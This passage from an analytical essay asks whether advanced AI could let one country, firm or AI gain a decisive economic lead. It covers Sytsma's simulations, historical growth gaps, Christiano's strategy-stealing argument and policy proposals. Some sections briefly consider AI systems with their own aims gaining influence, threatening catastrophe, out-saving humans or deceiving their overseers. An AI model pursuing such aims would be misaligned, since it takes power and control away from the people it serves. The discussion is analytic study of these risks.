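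| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β (beta) | How much using AI improves it, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ (rho) | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ (mu) | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ (tau) | How strongly a lack of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If investment responds quickly to new technology, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the usable deployment gap. If it responds slowly, 70% of that income gap appears at once and the rest follows as the leader accumulates capital, so slow investment delays divergence without preventing it.

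### When a lead widens

If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself. If λx is negative, the gap can still widen through deployment or hardware. When hardware is plentiful, better technology leads to wider use, which improves the technology further. The gaps then widen if

β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of this loop, and the right side reflects how fast the two gaps fade by themselves.

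Sytsma treats hardware as scarce when the leader's lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. The leader then has to turn its extra income into hardware before it can use AI more widely, and the gaps widen if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

One of Sytsma's illustrations, called the "stable gap", shows how much this can matter. All three λ coefficients are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05:

| Hardware | Strength of the loop | Strength of fading | Long-run result |
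|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Gaps double about every 5 years |
| Scarce | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 | Gaps halve about every 32 years |

With plentiful hardware, a technology gap of 1 sustains a deployment gap of about 2.7. That adds 0.53 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes 0.15, so the technology gap grows. With scarce hardware, the same technology gap sustains a hardware gap of 0.5, which adds 0.10 a year. This is less than copying removes, so the technology gap shrinks.

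Only the scarcity of hardware keeps this case stable, and the margin is small. If μ were 0.065 instead of 0.05, the gaps would widen. Sytsma chose the range of μ to represent annual AI investment of 0.3% to 10% of output, so this change is roughly equivalent to raising investment from 5% to 6.5% of output. Actual spending is much lower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, or around 1% of world output.

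### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every uncertain coefficient at random from its range, with all values equally likely. The runs fall into eight groups of 500, according to the length of the head start and the speed of investment:

| Head start | Gaps close (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow investment) |
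|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

For a gap to grow from equality to a hundredfold in 20 years, one side must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other, with annual compounding. Sytsma measures income per person, so the effect on economic power also depends on population. China has about four times America's population, so a hundredfold American lead would make America's total output about 25 times China's, while a Chinese lead of the same size would make China's about 400 times America's.

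In the remaining runs the gap widens more slowly, and after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower. Sytsma still counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap is growing, but a follower that close could probably do a lot to counter it.

Longer head starts make divergence more severe but barely change how often it occurs. The equations guarantee this because, once the head start has faded, doubling all the gaps doubles their yearly changes, so the size of a lead can't determine whether it grows. The small differences in the "gaps close" column are about as large as chance would produce in groups of 500.

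Before any feedback or fading, an average head start lasting two years would make the leader about seven times as rich per person as the follower. But Sytsma gives neither bloc a lasting edge, so every gap eventually either closes completely or widens without limit. In the single gap equation, a lasting edge can keep a gap at a fixed size.

That omission matters because permanent export controls could keep a hardware gap open even if nothing about AI were self-reinforcing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

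### How much depends on self-reinforcing technology

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Among the other 82, the main cause was almost always the leader's reinvestment in hardware. Only two runs reached that gap through the loop between deployment and technology alone, because a growing lead in deployment soon exceeds the lead in hardware. In Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

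The range for λx largely determines how common dominance is. Sytsma draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assume that technology reinforces itself. Separating those runs from the rest gives a very different picture from the overall averages:

| Technology gap, by itself | Runs (approximate) | Gaps close | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widens (λx above zero) | 2,500 | 0% | 78% |
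| Fades (λx below zero) | 1,500 | 56% | 5% |

The shares in the simulations are therefore not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. Someone who accepted every other range but gave self-reinforcing technology a one-in-ten chance would put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, instead of the 51% average across all runs.

Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.50 from the possible effects of automating AI research. The efficiency of AI software has recently doubled about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. If automation made this growth four times as fast for the leader alone, it would add 4.2 a year to the leader's rate. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology and that a quarter of the advantage remains after copying, which leaves about 0.5.

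But that figure is a growth differential, so it belongs in the equation as a constant edge. Sytsma uses it as λx, which multiplies the existing gap, so the gap grows faster as it widens. A constant edge of 0.5 would still produce a hundredfold technology gap in about nine years, but only if the follower didn't automate its own research during that time. With a λx of 0.5, an initial technology gap of 0.5 (a lead of 65%) would become a ratio with 33 digits after ten years. The linear equations can't describe an economy over ten years at the top of the range.

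Self-reinforcement may also be temporary. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up further research with how much harder the next improvement is to find. Progress amplifies itself while the speedup is larger, but the added difficulty can overtake it as researchers use up the opportunities within one approach to AI. Suppose λx is 0.25 for three years and then falls to −0.15. If nothing else affects the gap, a 65% lead in technology grows to a ratio of nearly three and then starts to shrink. If λx had stayed at 0.25, the ratio would have reached one hundred after about nine years.

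Burtsev also shows that a group of developers who share improvements can enter a self-amplifying phase even if none of them could do it alone. That kind of intelligence explosion would speed up followers too, so it would not necessarily turn one bloc's lead into dominance.

At the other end of the range, copying may be much faster than Sytsma allows. The most negative λx, −0.30, closes about 26% of the technology gap in a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival AI powers, with the follower closing about 10.6% of the gap each month by copying, or 72% in a year. At that rate, the gaps in the "stable gap" case would close even with plentiful hardware. Gan fitted this rate to a scenario rather than measuring it, and it applies to AI capability, while Sytsma's applies to the technology of a whole economy. Still, rivals have come close to the best AI models within months, so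 a range that stops at −0.30 looks narrow.

Sytsma notes that catch-up might also get stronger as the gap widens. The gap would then stop widening at some large but finite size. Suppose a gap adds 10% of itself each year, but copying subtracts 2% of the gap's square. The gap settles at 5, a ratio of about 148:1. If copying subtracts 5% of the square, it settles at 2, or about 7:1. A finite gap can still amount to dominance, depending on how quickly catch-up strengthens.

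### When the follower intervenes

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop a lead that was on course to reach a hundredfold gap. In the main test it acts once the leader's income per person is five times its own. Under "full-stack denial" it restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its investment and research. Under "ecosystem containment" it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy avoided by year 20:

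| Policy | Strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | Medium | 6% | 67% |
| Denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Late intervention usually fails against self-reinforcing technology, partly because the policies barely reduce the self-reinforcement. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, when λx can be as high as 0.5. A follower would do better in the model if it could slow the leader's research more or copy faster. Results from the other runs are more encouraging but come from only about 80 simulations.

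The high success rate in those runs is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If the follower can stop the leader 93% of the time after falling behind by a factor of five, its feasible policies can restore the balance, so the lead was not yet decisive.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this better when technology is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it begins early and half as often if it begins at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and the strength of denial makes a big difference at the fivefold gap.

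Timing matters in these simulations mainly because success means staying below a hundredfold gap until year 20, and with a later start the gap is already closer to that limit. A policy that changed the coefficients enough for gaps to close would close a large gap as surely as a small one. In reality, delay could do more damage, because a follower that has become much poorer may lack the money or expertise to carry out the policy.

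A poorer follower may also lack the means for denial from the start. Denial resembles US export controls on China, which work because America and its allies make things that China needs. The follower could do the same to a richer leader only if it or its partners controlled something equally hard to replace, such as ASML's chipmaking machines.

### Trade, alliances and politics

The two blocs make the same single good, so the fall in export prices that slows fast growers in Acemoglu and Ventura's model can't occur. Adding that effect would probably not change the most extreme results, because trade in Acemoglu and Ventura's model closes only about 1.1% of a gap each year, far too little to offset a λx of 0.25. The effect could matter in cases near the dividing line. Trade could also weaken the follower, as Sytsma points out, if cheap AI services from the leader reduced the follower's incentive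 to develop its own.

The model also leaves out third countries. Suppose the leader produces 50% of world output, the follower 10% and all other countries 40%. The leader is five times as large as the follower, but if the follower and the other countries formed a single bloc, it would immediately match the leader. Such coalitions often fail, however, as those against Qin did.

Governments would probably do more than Sytsma's two policies if a gap kept widening for 20 years. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises the United States to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a large lead would be hard to keep because current security can't stop a capable state from stealing AI models. If technology reinforced itself, one theft would only delay the gap's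 growth. Halving a technology gap that grows by itself at a λx of 0.25 sets it back by less than three years. Repeated theft would act as a lasting mean-reverting force, but the thief would still need chips to run the stolen models.

Sabotage could slow the leader more directly. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a one-round game. Both economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Sabotage might preserve a balance of economic power, but it would lower growth and raise the risk of war.

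An agreement to stop development could avoid some of that cost, but it might not last. In Gan's model, both countries pause AI research and pay to monitor each other. They keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a follower that cheated could catch up in 12 months at the start but in less than six after two years. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the warning time shrinks. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to the two countries after about 19 months, or after 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

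## What the cases share and what advanced AI would change

In every case so far, growth differentials that lasted for generations were small, and large ones were recent or ended quickly. This table gives one well-measured differential for each case:

| Faster grower | Differential (points a year) | Duration | Rise in ratio | Main force limiting the lead | What stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
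| Largest 1% of US corporations over the rest, by assets | 3 | 87 years | 14-fold | New firms | Neither the leading companies nor their share |
| Richest 1% of US households over the rest | 1.3 | 36 years | 1.6-fold | Spending and division among heirs | Neither the leading families nor their share |
| Richest countries over the poorest, per head | 1.3 | 120 years | 5-fold | Copying, though weak | Positions, mostly |
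| Britain over the rest of the world, in manufacturing | 2.1 | 130 years | 15-fold | Copying | Neither Britain's position nor the leader's share |
| Anthropic over OpenAI, in revenue | 170 | Under a year | 3.6-fold | Copying, and investors who fund rivals | Neither company's position |

None of these distributions kept its shape over the whole period, so a stationary distribution doesn't explain why nobody became dominant. Among firms and families, the top group was large to begin with and its members kept changing. Britain started with less than 2% of world manufacturing, so even a 15-fold rise in the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's took it to less than a quarter. If it had started with half, the same rise would have taken it to 94%.

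Slow growth also protected the balance. An actor can't outgrow a rival by more than its own growth rate unless the rival shrinks. If a leader grows by 3% a year and a rival that started at the same size doesn't grow, the leader needs about 153 years to become 99 times as large. If the leader doubles in size every year, it needs less than seven years. Advanced AI could therefore make dominance possible much sooner just by speeding up growth, even if every mean-reverting force stayed as strong as it is now.

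### Luck, copying and returns on capital

Many growth advantages fade because their cause was temporary, such as one good product or a decade of capable government. The gap they leave depends on how much growth happens before they fade. An advantage of three percentage points a year that lasts ten years leaves an actor 35% larger relative to its rival. If AI made both growth rates ten times as high but the advantage still lasted ten years, the actor would end up 20 times as large relative to its rival.

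Spells of luck might last as long as they do now if they depend on elections, wars or founders' careers, but they would get shorter if they depend on technology, because faster invention makes the best product obsolete sooner. OpenAI lost its first lead in model quality within a year, which suggests that technology matters more among AI developers. But AI could also make some advantages permanent. A company loses the advantage of a brilliant manager when that person retires, whereas it could keep running a brilliant AI manager indefinitely.

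Copying depends on whether followers can see what the leader does, understand it and afford to do the same. AI should help a lot with understanding, since it can study a rival's product around the clock. Theft would also become more valuable, because a stolen AI model can do the work itself if the thief has chips to run it on, whereas a spy who steals a factory's blueprints still has to find people who can build and run the factory.

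On the other hand, methods have often spread because employees changed jobs, and AI systems that do research for a company can't resign and join a competitor. A developer can also sell access to a model over the internet without letting customers examine it, so customers learn less than they would from a machine they could take apart. Copying will probably get faster, but it is much less certain that it will speed up as much as growth does.

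Falling returns on capital do not hold back the largest private investors, who can buy the same shares as everyone else. These falling returns help poorer countries catch up only because each country has its own workforce, so this effect would disappear if machines could do every job.

It might come back in another form if something else became scarce within each country. Suppose machines need land and energy. A country that has covered its best sites with solar panels and data centres would earn less from building more than an emptier country would. Countries' shares of world output would then drift towards their shares of usable land and energy. Russia, with about 11% of the world's land, might do well, and Japan badly. But foreigners could own the machines, and industry in space would not be limited by a country's land.

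### Entry, inheritance and trade

New firms need labor, money and customers. AI could make labor much easier to get, because a founder could rent the equivalent of a large staff by the hour. But the developer that rents out the AI could keep its best models for itself and enter any market that looked profitable. If machines become the entrepreneurs, as Trammell and Patel expect, turnover could rise among firms but fall among owners. Entry among countries is rare, and AI would make little difference to it.

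Consumption and division among heirs would restrain fortunes less if AI raised returns. In the earlier example, division lowers a fortune's growth by two percentage points a year, which is two fifths of a 5% return but only a tenth of a 20% return. Longer lives would reduce this loss further by making division less frequent. Many owners might respond to enormous wealth by spending more or giving it away, but wealth could still concentrate if a few kept reinvesting.

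AI would probably weaken the fall in export prices that slows fast-growing countries, because an automated economy could make more of what it needs at home. Other countries would keep some bargaining power for as long as they sold something the leader could not replace. But even at its present strength, the price effect would do little at very high growth rates. If it closed 1.1% of the gap each year, a country with a lasting advantage of 20 percentage points in annual growth would still pull ahead until the ratio between the two economies reached tens of millions to one.

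### Deliberate opposition

People can strengthen taxes, antitrust law and alliances when a lead looks dangerous, which they can't do with luck or inheritance. These measures work only while the leader's opponents are collectively stronger and act together. In the earlier example of one state with 40% of all resources and six with 10% each, the leader needed 40 years to pass half of the total if it grew one percentage point a year faster than the others. If it grew 50 points faster, it would need about ten months. Governments often take longer than that to negotiate a treaty or pass a law.

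AI might also speed up negotiation. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI assistants could find partners for their users, negotiate terms and make promises easier to enforce. It describes research by Andrew Critch and co-authors on programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If governments could use something similar, each member of an alliance would know in advance whether the others would stand by it, an assurance Qin's rivals never had. But Qin won partly by offering its enemies separate deals, and a modern leader could use the same technology to make such offers more credible.

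AI would probably make deliberate opposition to a leader more effective, but it would probably also make some governments less interested in opposing one. Governments now depend on large numbers of people for taxes and military service. If machines supplied both, a government would have less reason to tax the owners of those machines for everyone else's benefit.

### If everyone can copy the fastest grower

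The most general argument for stable shares is that if one actor finds a better way to grow, others can copy it. Christiano (2019) developed this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* to judge how dangerous it would be if AI systems with aims of their own controlled a small part of the world's resources.

Suppose such an AI controls 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, pointed out that the people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gained influence as effectively as the AI, all 100 actors would end up with equal shares, and people would still have 99%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with equal resources can do something similar and gain about as much. The influence must also be flexible, so that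 people can decide later what to use it for.

Many ways of gaining resources seem easy to imitate. If an AI makes money by trading stocks, people can have their own AIs make the same trades for their own accounts. Both δ and λ in the gap equation are then zero, and each party's share of resources stays the same. This preserves the starting distribution, whether it was balanced or unequal.

The argument works only between actors of similar size, because a large group can imitate a small one by dividing into parts but a small group can't act as if it were large. Christiano notes the same asymmetry between majorities and minorities in strategies that depend on cooperating with people who share one's values. The leader in Davidson's argument grows faster because it is bigger, so the assumption gives no protection against it.

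Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. These matter most for a balance of economic power:

| What others may be unable to copy | Example | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows its owner's aims | People can build powerful AI but can't make it want what they want | Most important failure |
| Lasting aims | A noble in the 16th century can't ensure that later generations share the same values | Most obvious failure historically, but less worrying in future |
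| Easy persuasion | A simple ideology wins converts faster than a complicated one | A concern even before AI is powerful |
| Threats | Agents with 1% of resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half | Could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | An actor that doesn't mind extinction uses productive but dangerous technology | Probably not a big deal |
| Close coordination | AI systems with clearly defined aims form one coalition, while people remain divided | Probably not a big problem |
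| Saving everything | An AI spends nothing on present enjoyment | A one-time advantage |

The last row deserves more concern than Christiano gives it. In his example, the AI devotes all of its 1% to influencing the future, while people devote only a tenth of their 99%, so the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence. This is a one-time advantage if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest everything it earns. But if they instead reinvest a tenth of their returns each year and spend the rest, then at a 20% return their wealth grows by 2% a year and the AI's by 20%. The AI catches up with everyone else combined in about 26 years and keeps gaining after that. Trammell and Patel's argument about savers has the same form. Christiano does suggest that a majority could take back the advantage by taxing savers.

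His answer to close coordination shows that stable expected shares are not enough for a balance. One method he suggests is for people to concentrate their influence through lotteries. If 99 people with 1% each put everything into a lottery, each would have a one-in-99 chance of controlling 99%. Nobody's expected share would change, but the winner would be dominant.

In the comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai questioned whether people could imitate an AI if they couldn't understand what it was doing. An assistant that defers to its user's judgement will repeat the user's mistakes, and a rival AI could exploit them. Christiano replied that users need not choose the strategy themselves, because they can ask their AI to make them money and keep them in control of it. This works only if AI reliably does what people ask, which is the condition in the first row of the table.

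Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He also noted that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. In a balance of economic power, imitation and deliberate opposition therefore support each other. Imitation prevents a small, fast-growing actor from becoming a majority, and the others can act against it while it is still a minority.

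### Whether a single power is inevitable

Many people think that one power will eventually prevail. The simplest argument is that a single permanent takeover would end the balance for good, so the balance has to survive every crisis. If the chance of a permanent takeover were 1% a year, the chance of one happening would be about 63% within a century and 95% within three centuries.

In the past, however, dominance was not permanent. Qin's dynasty fell within fifteen years of unifying China, and the United States had no serious rival after the Cold War but faced one again within a generation. If periods of balance lasted 150 years on average and periods of dominance lasted 50, the world would be in balance three quarters of the time. Advanced AI could make dominance last. A ruler with automated surveillance and an automated army would have less to fear from a revolt, a military coup or incompetent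 heirs.

History provides evidence both for and against a tendency for power to consolidate. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely self-governing territories in 1648, and about a dozen countries cover the same land today. But the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, mainly because empires broke up. Around 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would have died out, collapsed into barbarism or come under a single world government. None of these happened. Nuclear deterrence proved more stable than he expected, perhaps because nobody developed a reliable defence against missiles. If AI produces such a defence, Russell's reasoning could apply again.

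Some people suspect that a single power seems inevitable mainly because central control is easier to imagine than an arrangement among many powers. Even if they are right, a single power could still be inevitable.

How far an AI developer can extend its lead depends largely on how many rounds of self-improvement it can complete during that lead. If an AI needs three to six months to train its successor, a developer seven months ahead can complete one or two rounds before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. If each round took a week, it could complete about 30. The leader would then have to use its better AI to gain power over others before they caught up. It might be able to sabotage their computers in time, but winning elections or buying up suppliers would probably take too long. Current training times therefore make it more likely that several powers will remain, though an AI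 that could improve itself without retraining might advance much faster.

A single power could also emerge without any sudden breakthrough. In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that economies of scale tend to make leads grow, because an actor with twice the resources can often make more than twice the progress. In his view, the inefficiency of large organisations and the spread of knowledge to others have kept this in check, but technology is weakening both constraints. Automation lets a few people run a huge operation, and companies can sell products that customers cannot inspect or modify.

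The growth records of large companies show little sign that inefficiency slows them down. It may have mattered more for empires, and it could restrain a company that tried to run most of an economy. Copies of one AI system could have fewer conflicts of interest than a million employees and could exchange information much faster. If so, AI would remove this limit at the scale where it might otherwise have begun to restrain growth.

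### Should anyone want a balance?

The more independent powers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do something catastrophic. Suppose that AI lets 100 actors build a weapon that could end civilisation, and each has a 0.1% chance of using it in any year. The chance that at least one does so is nearly 10% a year, compared with 0.1% if there were only one actor. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* counts this among the main dangers of a world of many AI powers, along with constant fear of a takeover and situations in which everyone ends up worse off by acting in their own interest.

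In an arms race, for example, each developer may skip safety tests because it expects its rivals to skip them. Competition could also do damage more slowly. If some AI systems put everything into growth while others spend part of their resources on helping people, the helpful ones will lose share.

The case for a balance is that a single power has its own dangers, which nobody else can correct. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists several. The ruling organisation could impose its values on everyone permanently, or it could stagnate. Ruthless people would compete to lead it. Fewer outsiders could notice if its AI systems were deceiving it, and one accident or successful attack could disable everything at once. In the example of 100 actors, a single power is safer only if it can keep the weapon from everyone else and is not much more likely to misuse it than they were.

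Trying to establish a single power is dangerous too. Rivals with nuclear weapons might attack first if they expected to lose their independence, for the reasons in Powell's model. A race is also most intense when the winner takes everything. If a developer that falls a few months behind loses only some customers, it has less reason to cut corners on safety. Developers can also learn from the failures of early AI systems if none of those systems is powerful enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

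*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that unipolar rule has historically been associated with totalitarianism and even genocide. The claim is more convincing for power within a country than between countries. There were few wars between states in the quarter-century after the Cold War, when the United States was by far the strongest state. The dominant power's values evidently matter a great deal, but a balance offers some protection when nobody can be sure what those values will be in fifty years.

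Better defences would make a balance safer without concentrating power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each part of a computer only the access it needs. An attacker who breaks into one part can't use it to control the rest. Mathematicians can prove that this separation holds, and systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Nobody has an equivalent defence against biological weapons, so the argument for preserving a balance is stronger if the main danger is cyberattacks than if it is engineered diseases.

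Another possibility is a single authority with a narrow task. A coalition of countries could use AI to stop anyone from building the most destructive weapons or a more dangerous AI, and leave each country to govern itself in other respects. That might preserve pluralism, but only for as long as the authority kept to its task, and an authority strong enough to disarm every country would also be strong enough to rule them.

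Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares merging the West's most advanced AI development into one project with keeping several projects. It tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but describes this conclusion as very uncertain.

### Spreading AI by law

Governments could try to preserve a balance by making leaders share what they know. Buterin favours this approach and points out that many existing rules have this effect. The European Union requires phones to use a common charging socket, China has made foreign companies share technology with local partners, and bans on non-compete agreements let employees take their skills to a rival. Unlike a tax on size, such rules can speed up followers without taking anything the leader already has, though they reduce what it can earn from secrets.

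*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the group behind *AI 2027*, goes much further. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and developers have to publish all their research. Because progress no longer accelerates and nobody can keep methods secret, other companies catch up with the leaders. The plan also recommends limiting the gap between the AI that developers use internally and the AI they offer to everyone else. Even *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which criticises the plan, supports this limit because it would make outsiders and insiders more equal.

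Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects that the plan would move power from companies to governments, which have committed more of history's worst abuses. It would let officials monitor data centres and shut down most of the computing power used for training. He also thinks that compulsory publication would weaken the incentive to innovate, and that it would spread less capability than the plan assumes because computing power has become more important relative to new methods. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (July 2026) answers that the US government can already inspect data centres and take control of AI companies. It says publication would let the public and foreign governments see what officials can see now, and more companies and countries would have a say in how AI develops.

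The reply is persuasive about secrecy but less so about coercion. A government that could seize a company in an emergency does not have the same power as one with a permanent system for controlling every large data centre. Krier's point about computing power also implies a limit on what compulsory sharing of any kind can achieve. Publishing every method could shorten China's lag of a few months in model quality, but it would leave America's sevenfold lead in computing power intact. To narrow both gaps, governments would have to share chips or limit how many the leader can use. Either would require more of the central control that Krier fears.
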